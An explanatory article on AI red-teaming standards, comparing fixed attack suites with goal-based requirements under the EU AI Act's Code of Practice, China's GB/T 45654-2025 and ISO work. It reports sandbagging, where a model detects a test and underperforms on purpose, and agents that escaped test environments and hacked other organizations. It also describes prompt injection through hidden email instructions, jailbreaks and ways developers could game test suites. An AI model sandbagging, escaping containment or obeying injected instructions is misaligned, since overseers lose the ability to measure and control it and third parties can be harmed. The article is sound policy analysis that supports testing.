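# Fixed attack suites and goal-based requirements in AI red-teaming standards

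## What red-teaming is and what a standard can require of it

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. In AI red-teaming, people or other AI models try to get a model to give harmful help, leak data or take an action that its operator forbade. Developers do this before they release a model, and governments and standards bodies have started to recommend or require it. They can specify the attacks that a tester must run, or they can specify what the test must establish and let the tester choose the attacks. Specified attacks are easier to repeat and audit, but they become less useful as developers fix the weaknesses that known attacks exploit.

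The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red represented the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. AI developers took the term from cybersecurity, and its meaning became less precise. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that this definition doesn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look, with what resources, or what happens to the findings.

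### The basic terms

At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave. In one challenge described by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they had to get a model to expose a fake credit card number. Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that answers customers and reads the emails they send. Before launch, testers plant ten made-up card numbers in the records that the chatbot can see, and the shop instructs it never to disclose one.

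A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Examples include the shop's instruction, the training that makes the model refuse, and a filter that scans its replies. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer who gets the chatbot to reveal a card number has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

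In prompt injection, someone sends the shop an email with instructions hidden in it, and the chatbot reads the email during its ordinary work and follows those instructions instead of its user's task. When the target is an agent, a model that acts through software tools, people also call this agent hijacking. Usage varies. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* calls the email attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's own attempts to override the system's instructions. Testing the model alone can miss problems because the inbox and the reply filter are not part of the model. Microsoft's account of its own practice, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), emphasizes emulating real attacks against whole systems.

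A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The chatbot may resist a bored customer with ten minutes but fail against a fraud ring with a month, so the claim "the chatbot is safe" means little unless it specifies the attacker. It also matters whether the attacker learns from failure. They may use a static attack, which stays the same whatever the system does, or an adaptive attack, which they develop or adjust against the particular system under test.

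Testers usually report an attack success rate, a term with at least two meanings. Suppose they try twenty times to extract each of the ten card numbers, and 10 of the 200 attempts work. The rate is 5 percent as a share of attempts. As a share of harmful goals, it is 100 percent if each success exposed a different number, but 10 percent if all ten exposed the same one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the parts of such a measurement names. A base prompt P is the plain harmful request. A transformation τ turns it into an attack. The system L produces a reply, and a judge J, which may be a person or a program, marks the reply 1 for success or 0 for failure. For n base prompts with one attempt each, the rate is

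ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ)

The judge is a proxy for what the testers care about, and it can be wrong. For example, a program that looks for sixteen digits in a row will miss a card number that the chatbot spells out in words. Chouldechova and her coauthors treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the threat model defines. Two rates are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a comparison that a larger sample would not make valid.

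### Three things called an attack suite

An attack suite is a set of attacks fixed before the test and run the same way on every system. What is fixed varies a good deal between suites.

A fixed attack suite may be a list of prompts. The tester sends each one and records the reply. No other kind of AI testing is more repeatable, but the same prompt can get different replies on different runs, so a careful tester sends each prompt several times.

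A standard may specify a list of techniques for reworking a request, such as wrapping it in a role-play or putting it into an unusual encoding. The tester writes the actual prompts, so two testers with the same list will produce different ones, and the better writer will probably find more failures.

A fixed suite may also be a set of attack programs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes attacks, a second judges the replies, and a third is the target. In many such programs, the attacking model receives the result of each attempt and tries again. The same code therefore generates different prompts for each system, so a fixed suite of this sort can deliver adaptive attacks, but only if the tester runs it afresh on each system. If the tester instead reuses prompts that the program developed against another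 model, the attacks are static.

A program that refines attack prompts can succeed where a fixed list of prompts fails. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 attack prompts for each of 45 sets of instructions. The prompts did not work as written, and the researchers got successes to study only after an established attack program refined the prompts step by step. A tester with only the original prompts would probably have reported that the target models were safe.

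### From fixed prompts to stated outcomes

Red-teaming requirements range from prescriptive ones, which specify the tests to run, the number of tests and the pass mark, to goal-based ones, which specify what the testing must establish. The table shows five points on this range, with invented figures for the shop's chatbot.

| What the standard fixes | Example | What the tester decides |
|---|---|---|
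| Prompts | Send these 500 messages; at most 5 replies may contain a card number | Almost nothing |
| Techniques | Try role-play, unusual encodings and text hidden in emails | The wording, and the number of tries |
| Attack classes | Cover attacks by the user and attacks through material the chatbot reads | The techniques within each class |
| Attacker and budget | Act as a fraudster with a customer account, no inside knowledge and 40 hours | Any attack open to that fraudster |
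| Outcome | Show that outsiders cannot obtain a card number | The attacker to assume, the effort and the attacks |

China's national standard for generative AI, which has question banks and pass marks, is towards the top of this table, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is towards the bottom.

Attack classes need an agreed way of sorting attacks. Security practitioners already use two public catalogs, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new draft taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). It sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST intends other standards to draw on it. Classes are attractive because they help testers achieve broad coverage. *Ask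 What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes red-teamers organizing their work by class of attack or type of harm to survey everything that could go wrong with a system. A class also remains useful after any one technique in it stops working. However, a tester can mark a class as covered after only a weak attempt.

A rule that states an outcome can still be precise. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of US regulators and researchers, contrast two rules about plants beside railroad track. One says that vegetation must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility. The other says that it must stay at least three feet from the track. Both set outcomes, and an inspector can check the second with a tape measure. For AI, the difficulty is measurement. Even a rule that seems to state only an outcome, such as "fewer than 1 percent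 of attacks may succeed," requires someone to specify which attacks, and doing so moves the rule back up the table, toward a prescribed method. Workshop participants noticed the same shift in nuclear safety, where a broad performance goal can come with a compulsory and very detailed method of computer modeling.

A standard can add process requirements to any row. For example, it can require that the tester write down a threat model beforehand, that the team include someone who knows the subject, and that the team log what it tried. The 2024 paper by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues offers a set of such questions for before, during and after the exercise, including whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's and who is responsible for fixing what the team finds. Process requirements don't prescribe any attack, but they make it harder to present an afternoon of casual prompting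 as a red-team exercise.

### Who wants what

The 2023 executive order directed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, and NIST asked the public for advice. In February 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit research group, submitted *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024). It recommended that guidelines for evaluations focus on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods, because "rigid methods for model evaluation may quickly become obsolete". For dangerous capabilities, for example, a standard should specify what testers need to find out about a model's ability to help with, say, a chemical weapon, but not how to draw that ability out.

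In the same response, IAPS also urged NIST to define the different types of red-teaming, give guidance on threat modeling, set minimum resources for outside auditors, and recommend simulating well-funded and persistent adversaries. In the table's terms, IAPS was arguing for the fourth row plus a good deal of process.

Others complained that red-teaming lacked the standardized practices needed to compare models meaningfully, including Lee (2024) in *No Safety Without Standards* and the law firm Fenwick in *Developments Toward Standardizing AI 'Red Teaming'* (2024). The international standards bodies have since taken this up. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project to provide "technology-agnostic guidance" on red-teaming, covering terms, objectives, attack vectors, planning and execution. In April 2026, Singapore announced a proposal for a companion standard on benchmarking and red-teaming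 (Indiplomacy, 2026). ISO/IEC's summary of the proposal includes methods for analyzing and interpreting results. Judging by those scopes, common practice will mean shared vocabulary and procedure more than a shared list of prompts.

A third complaint was that people had come to find the word reassuring without learning much from it. In a 2024 paper, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote that treating red-teaming as a panacea for every possible risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that protects little. People often quote the paper as applying that label to all red-teaming, but it allowed that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors. Its evidence included six real exercises, which differed widely in goals, staffing and disclosure. All six turned up problems, and none led a developer to hold back a model. In one of them, testers on a time limit kept returning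 to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit.

Three of those authors, Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari, published much better evidence with new coauthors in November 2026. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which the instructions to testers vary. Then they ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, using the same attack program with different instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7 percent when they didn't. These two results are only suggestive, because all the instructions came from five templates and something else in a template could have caused the differences. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the type of harm named in the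 instructions, which the researchers varied directly. Changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31).

Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never told testers to look for. When testers write their own instructions, the difference between two models' scores may come from the instructions. A standard can make scores easier to compare by fixing the instructions, but then every tester will miss whatever those instructions leave out.

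NIST has recently leaned towards rules that allow for change. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, in the style of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating.

### When each kind of rule works

Regulators of food, chemicals and cars faced this choice long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity to which they apply. A technology-based rule, the equivalent of a prescriptive requirement, tells the firm what to do or install. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan. American meat processors, for example, must identify the hazards at each step of production, set limits at the critical points, monitor them and keep records.

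Performance rules work only if the government can measure the required result at reasonable cost. Prescriptive rules work only if firms are similar and their technology is stable, because otherwise one instruction will not suit them all for long. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where the result is hard to measure and the firms are varied or changing.

Red-teaming complicates the scheme because there are two parties to regulate. A fixed list of prompts with a pass mark is prescriptive for the tester, but it is a performance standard for the developer, who may pass it by any means available. It therefore has the problems that Coglianese described in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). Firms cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions for seven years. They also meet the letter of a rule at the expense of its purpose. And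 regulators focus too narrowly, as with early child-resistant medicine bottles, which were so hard to open that frustrated adults left the caps off. The shop's chatbot could pass a card-number test by refusing every question about payment, including a customer's question about a refund.

AI suits neither simple kind of rule very well when judged by the two conditions. It is easy to check whether one reply contains a card number, but impossible to run every conversation that might produce one. A red team may therefore find nothing because the system is strong or because the team is weak. Catastrophic misuse is even harder to measure. The 2002 workshop observed that regulators cannot measure performance directly for rare disasters and have to rely on predictions, and one participant feared "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that make their own predictions. As for likeness and stability,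 Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for uniform design standards or even uniform performance tests. They favor management-based rules and list red-teaming among the practices that such rules could require.

Some evidence from other fields supports that preference. Coglianese and Crum cite declines in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after governments imposed planning requirements. But such requirements are useful only to the extent that someone can recognize a good plan, and Coglianese and Lazer admit that "good management" is ambiguous. A small developer with no security staff may also prefer to be told exactly what to run, as small firms in other industries often do.

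In practice, most regimes mix the types. For well-specified risks, Coglianese and Crum would keep prescriptive rules, such as requiring a chatbot to refer users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. The 2002 workshop described another mixture, the equivalency clause, under which a rule prescribes a method but lets a firm use its own if it can show that its method works at least as well. In red-teaming, such a clause would let a developer replace the listed attacks with better ones, provided someone is competent to judge which are better.

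## Stating the goal: harm, attacker, effort and pass condition

Suppose a standard for shop chatbots contains a single test. The chatbot is given suite X, a fixed list of 500 attack prompts, and passes if fewer than 5 percent of them succeed. An auditor can check the result in an afternoon. But the chatbot can leak card numbers in response to 24 of the prompts and still pass, and a fraudster needs only one prompt that works. The developer can also train the chatbot to refuse those 500 prompts and leave it vulnerable to others.

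A drafter who replaces the suite with a goal has to write down several things that the suite settled by default.

### Building the clause

The clause has to name the harm, because testers can't tell from "the chatbot must be secure" what to attempt, and a judge can't tell whether they succeeded. "The chatbot must not disclose a stored card number" is much better, although the drafter should add that a number spelled out in words or sent in two halves also counts. If the clause leaves the harm open, testers will pick one, probably the easiest to elicit, as they did in one exercise that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed.

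The clause also has to describe the attacker and their access. If developers are free to choose, they will test against a weak attacker, such as the bored customer, rather than a strong one, such as the fraud ring. The clause has to state whether the attacker can only type in the chat window or can also send emails that the chatbot reads, and whether they can open a new account when the shop blocks the old one. If it doesn't mention email, a developer can leave prompt injection out of the test and still comply.

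The clause needs to set a minimum effort, because a team could report no successful attacks after either an hour or a month of trying. Hours are the simplest unit, though a drafter could also count money, computing power or attempts. The clause must also require testers to adapt their attacks. Otherwise, a developer could meet a 40-hour minimum by running a fixed list of attacks slowly.

The clause should also tie the test result to a particular model version, with its instructions, tools and filters, and list the changes that void that result. Otherwise, the shop might test its chatbot with a strict reply filter, then loosen the filter a week after launch because customers complained. The result would then apply to a system that no customer uses.

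Without a pass condition, the exercise produces findings and people then argue about whether they matter. For card numbers, the condition can be strict, allowing no disclosures within the stated effort. It also needs a second part, because a chatbot that refuses every question about payment would easily meet the first.

The last element is evidence. An auditor who receives only a summary can confirm that a test took place, but not that it was done well. A log of every attempt, including failures, shows how hard the testers tried. A threat model written before testing prevents the developer from later describing only an attacker that the chatbot withstood.

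Put together, the clause might read:

> The developer shall show that a fraudster cannot obtain a stored card number from the chatbot in any form. The developer shall show this before launch and again after any change to the model, its instructions, tools or filters, or the data it can reach. The fraudster has customer accounts and can email the shop, but has no inside knowledge. Testers shall spend at least 40 hours attacking the version of the chatbot that customers will use, and adjust their attacks to its replies. The chatbot passes if it discloses no card number and completes at least 95 percent of the ordinary customer requests that the auditor supplies. The developer shall write the threat model before testing starts and keep it for three years with the exact configuration and a log of every attempt.

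The ordinary customer requests are also a fixed suite, but this does little harm here because the developer already has commercial reasons to do well on them.

### How a reluctant developer would pass

A developer can comply with this clause by assigning the 40 hours to two interns who adjust their attacks and log everything but find nothing. Requiring qualified testers helps somewhat, but a qualified tester who knows the client hopes for no findings might not try hard to produce any.

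Laboratories deal with a similar problem by running a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. The auditor could do the same by giving the testers a second copy of the chatbot with a deliberate flaw in it, without telling them which copy is which. If they miss the flaw, their clean result on the real chatbot doesn't count, so the developer gains nothing by using the interns. The auditor has to choose the flaw, because the developer would choose an easy one. Testing both copies roughly doubles the cost of the exercise, and it shows only that the testers can find flaws of that kind.

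The developer has another way out, which is to repeat the exercise. Suppose that competent testers would break a weak chatbot in 70 percent of 40-hour exercises. If the developer commissions five exercises, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one comes back clean is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The developer files the clean one. A chatbot that most competent teams can break therefore passes about five times in six. To close both gaps, the drafter can add:

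> The developer shall register every exercise with the auditor before it starts and report its results. A clean result counts only if the testers also find a flaw that the auditor has placed in a second copy of the chatbot. Any disclosure is a failure until the developer has fixed its cause and a new 40-hour exercise on the fixed chatbot has produced no disclosures.

The clause is now many times longer than "run suite X and score below 5 percent", and the test is far more expensive. For a small company, it may not be worth the expense.

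### The European Union's rule

The European Union has put a goal of this kind into law for the most capable models. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duty took effect in August 2025. It specifies the harm, in very broad terms, and some of the evidence, but not the attacker, the effort, the version or the pass condition.

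A provider can fill those gaps by following a code of practice, and can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonized standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request). A provider that met a harmonized standard would be legally presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

The code that exists is the work of independent experts. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the duties on safety and security in a chapter of 40 pages. The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, and later confirmed it, together with the AI Board, as an adequate voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

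The Code is fairly specific about the harm. Signatories must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios showing how each risk could arise.

Signatories can mostly choose their own evaluation methods. The examples listed include red-teaming, question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. Signatories must include some open-ended testing aimed at unexpected behavior, and their evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". A fixed attack suite can therefore fall out of compliance once research has moved past it, even if nobody amends the rule. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly when this happens.

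Much of the testing detail in Appendix 3 of the chapter concerns elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. A capable model may perform poorly because the tester is weak, or because the model detects the test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimize both problems, such as giving the model more computing time and better tools, or training it further. At a minimum, the elicitation must match both what the misusers in the relevant risk scenario could manage and how people will probably use the model, including any software tools attached to it.

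The requirement to match the misuser is the closest the Code comes to a threat model for red-teaming. It is a good idea because the required effort rises as attackers improve. But the signatory writes the scenario, so one that imagines an amateur attacker only has to match an amateur. The Code is much more exact about outsiders who try to steal a model. Its glossary describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation and starts with no access to the company. The Code has no such description of people who try to jailbreak the model through its ordinary interface.

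Signatories must test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or further training meant to strip out refusals. The more the safety case depends on the safeguards, the broader and deeper the testing must be. Refusals hardly matter if a developer argues that its model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but if the developer concedes that the model has the knowledge and argues that it will refuse, the case rests on the refusals and they need much more severe testing. Signatories must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective in future. A score on a fixed suite can't measure that likelihood, because the suite covers only attacks that people had already thought of.

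Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. To measure capabilities, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. To measure safeguards, they need the version that has them. The developer's report to the regulator must compare the risk with safeguards against the risk from the fully elicited model. A clause that only requires testing "the model" would let a developer run the capability test on a version that refuses to answer and report that it found little capability.

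The Code specifies the evaluation team's qualifications but is vague about how much effort should go into attacks. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, and indicative qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. However, that period covers designing, debugging, running and analyzing the evaluation, so the time spent attacking may be much shorter.

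The signatory also sets its own pass condition. It defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for attackers getting around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable by its own criteria, the signatory may not proceed.

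The evidence rules are the most concrete part. Before release, the signatory must normally give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that includes all relevant evaluation results and explains how the testers elicited and scored the model's behavior. The report must also state the conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1 percent of attacks succeed, five random samples will contain no successful attack about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). But signatories must also hand over any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

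The Code still uses fixed tests in supporting roles. During development, signatories can run automated evaluations that trigger fuller testing when results warrant it. A new model can also qualify for lighter duties if it scores no higher than an already accepted model on a set of lightweight benchmarks and nothing else about it suggests greater risk.

### Who decides, and who enforces

The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't meet the state-of-the-art standard merely by pointing out that its competitors do the same thing. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

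The developer first decides which methods qualify. It must keep a written justification for its choice, which the AI Office can ask for and disagree with. The office can also issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and it will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Two years is a long time in this field, which is presumably why the drafters used a phrase whose meaning can change between reviews. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

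The AI Office couldn't enforce any of these duties for the first year, until its powers began on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38 people.

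The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

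The Commission then had something more definite to ask about, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organizations. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said officials were still analyzing the replies to the first requests and had sent both companies further questions about the incidents. She added that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

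A formal case about these incidents might still not settle what counts as state-of-the-art red-teaming, because the Commission could focus on how the companies contained and monitored their agents.

### The international standards

The international standards bodies could supply some of the missing detail, but their red-teaming project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, is at an early stage. It started at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. In August 2026, the catalog of the German standards institute DIN still listed it as an "approved work item" (AWI), the status of a project before its first working draft. It will be a technical specification (TS), a type of document that ISO uses for subjects still under development.

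The standard's scope describes "technology-agnostic guidance" that will follow ISO/IEC's existing software-testing standards and could help a drafter write a threat model. But a standard meant for every kind of AI system can hardly specify the harm, the attacker or the threshold for a particular one. The regulator or customer who cites it will have to add those.

Part 8, the companion that Singapore announced, was still a proposal in April 2026. In a notice, BSI, the British standards body, argues for a new standard on testing language models that appears to be part 8. BSI cites red-teaming guidance from Japan's AI safety institute and joint tests by a network of such institutes. The proposed standard would describe the advantages and limitations of the various approaches. BSI also notes that two existing testing standards apply to any type of AI system and offer only high-level guidance.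 One of them is part 2 of the same series, published in November 2025, which helps testers choose methods according to a system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025). If part 8 is more specific to language models, it will probably be more useful to testers than part 7, and it will also become outdated sooner.

Neither document would automatically become a harmonized standard under the AI Act. Under the Code, however, signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions.

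### Are goals too vague to enforce?

The European think tank interface points out that overly vague rules leave companies unsure what they must do to comply. Regulators also worry that they can't prove a company has broken such rules.

The chatbot clause deals with most of this. An inspector can establish from records whether the testers could send emails, spent 40 hours and found the auditor's flaw, and whether someone loosened the filter afterwards. It is harder to judge whether a fraudster with no inside knowledge is the right attacker to worry about, or whether 40 hours is enough, but the drafter settled both questions in advance. The drafter may have chosen badly, but the developer still knows what the clause requires. The remaining disputes would mainly be about the quality of the attacks, which the auditor's flaw only partly checks.

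The objection applies more strongly to the Code, because the signatory describes the misuser and sets the pass condition. The AI Office might have to show, to win a case about weak red-teaming, that a developer's scenario was not demanding enough or that its methods were behind the forefront of research, and experts can disagree about both. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations (summarized in November in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

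Still, a signatory has to write down its criteria, and the AI Office can hold it to them. If a developer writes a scenario with skilled attackers but its records show only an afternoon of testing with stock prompts, the breach isn't hard to prove. The Code is much harder to enforce against a careful developer that sets itself easy targets. The AI Office could reduce this problem without reopening the Code by issuing guidance that describes a typical misuser's skills, time and budget, as the glossary already does for outsiders who try to steal a model.

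## Prescribing the test: question banks, attack classes and pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies several things that the European Code leaves to the developer. In force since November 1, 2025, it lists 31 risks and requires that at least 90 percent of what a model generates contain none of them. An appendix describes how many test questions to write, how many to ask and which scores count as a pass. The standard is mainly for services offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilize people, and it supports the procedure providers follow to file these services with the internet regulator.

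### Requirements and reference methods

Clause 5.2 of the standard, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), sets the 90 percent mark for a sample of the model's replies. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are harms to individuals' rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Leaking a card number from the shop's chatbot would presumably count as a violation of someone's personal information rights.

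The requirement is less binding than it looks. A database entry titled *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists the document as a recommended national standard (the "T" in its code stands for "recommended"). Its numbered clauses state duties, but the official text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels both appendices informative. Those appendices contain the list of risks and the test method, and clause 5.2 refers to them only in an explanatory note. CSET's English translation obscures this by using "shall" for some of the appendix's figures, such as the size of the question bank, where the Chinese has no such verb. A provider could therefore argue that it reached 90 percent by some other method, but few will probably try, since the standard also provides the appendix as a reference for the authorities and outside assessors.

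The binding clause is stricter than the appendix on refusals. It requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The appendix turns this into pass marks that allow some failures to refuse and some unnecessary refusals.

Another note defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing. The 90 percent mark therefore applies to the model without the filter that scans the shop chatbot's replies. This makes the mark less lenient than it sounds, because other clauses require providers to screen what users type and to suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. But there is no pass mark for the whole service with those safeguards in place. An assessor checks the safeguards by reading documents, looking for published rules and interviewing the staff who monitor the service.

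### What the question banks fix

Appendix B describes three question banks. The provider should update each at least once a month, and each should cover every language and medium the service supports.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 on each of 17 risks, 20 on each of the other 14 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of replies acceptable on both checks |
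| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 on each of the same 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 on each of a range of topics, such as Chinese history, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank is a good idea because it catches a model that refuses everything. Its topics include China's political system and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by having the model avoid politics altogether.

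The appendix fixes size, coverage and refresh rate, but the provider writes the questions. Two providers can both file scores of 95 percent even if one wrote subtle questions and the other wrote crude ones that any recent model would refuse. The coverage minimums also account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 general questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the provider can write the other 870 about whichever risks its model handles best.

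Because the pass mark applies to the whole bank, a model can also pass while failing every question on a particular risk, such as leaking personal data. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 on each of the seven harms to individuals' rights. If the model fails all 140 of those but answers the rest acceptably, it scores 93 percent and passes. The refusal test wouldn't detect these failures, because it covers only the 17 risks under core values and discrimination.

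Protection is better for the 17 risks because the refusal test also covers them. On the general bank alone, a model could fail all 200 questions on four of these risks and still score exactly 90 percent. But if it also answered the questions on those four risks that it should refuse, at least 80 out of 500, its refusal rate would be at most 84 percent and it would fail. A model that failed on only one of the 17, such as promoting terrorism, could refuse 96 percent of the refusal bank, and would then pass a test of 300 questions drawn at random from it about 19 times in 20.

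### Harmful questions without attacks

The appendix requires these question banks to cover the risks, but none of the questions has to be an attack. A customer who asks the chatbot outright for someone else's card number is asking a harmful question, which becomes an attack on the safeguards if the customer disguises it or builds up to it over a long conversation. Providers may choose to add jailbreaks like these to their banks.

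The standard covers attacks in a separate clause, 5.3, which requires providers to monitor inputs continuously and guard against injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. The matching test in Appendix B consists of reading the provider's monitoring documents and logs. A provider can therefore pass every test of the model's output without anyone trying to jailbreak the model. CSET's translators used "safety" in most places for the Chinese word *anquan*, which can also mean "security", because they read the text as mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

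The standard comes closest to red-teaming in its clause on training. Clause 5.1 suggests, as an example, that providers build a bank of questions that can make their own model produce risky output, use it to improve the model, and run it again after every update. The last step is a regression test, which repeats old attacks to check that fixed weaknesses stay fixed. This is sensible, but the standard has no instruction to keep those questions out of the bank used for the official score. If the same questions serve both purposes, a score of 90 percent mostly shows that the model has learned its provider's questions. Monthly updates don't help much if the provider can train on the new questions too.

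TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes Chinese agencies that work like test-prep services. Companies pay them to help train chatbots to pass the exam. The article describes a 2,000-question exam that models must handle correctly. The standard is less strict, because the assessor draws 1,000 questions for each check and allows 100 bad replies.

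Outsiders can rarely see how a model did on its tests. The standard requires providers to publish a service's limitations and a summary of its models and algorithms, but not its test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found a published safety result for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Many of the models were released before the standard took effect, and the companies may have tested privately, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they test.

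The Chinese state may soon write more of the questions itself. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for AI models. If every provider had to face the same questions, none could choose easy ones for itself, though providers might still find out the questions and train on them.

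### Four levels of attack and one grade

The World Digital Technology Academy's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (WDTA, 2024), or AI-STR-02, prescribes a test made of attacks, sorted into four levels by what the attacker knows. Its lead authors all worked at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, and its reviewers included people from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. In July 2025, WDTA (2025) presented a separate standard for testing single AI agents.

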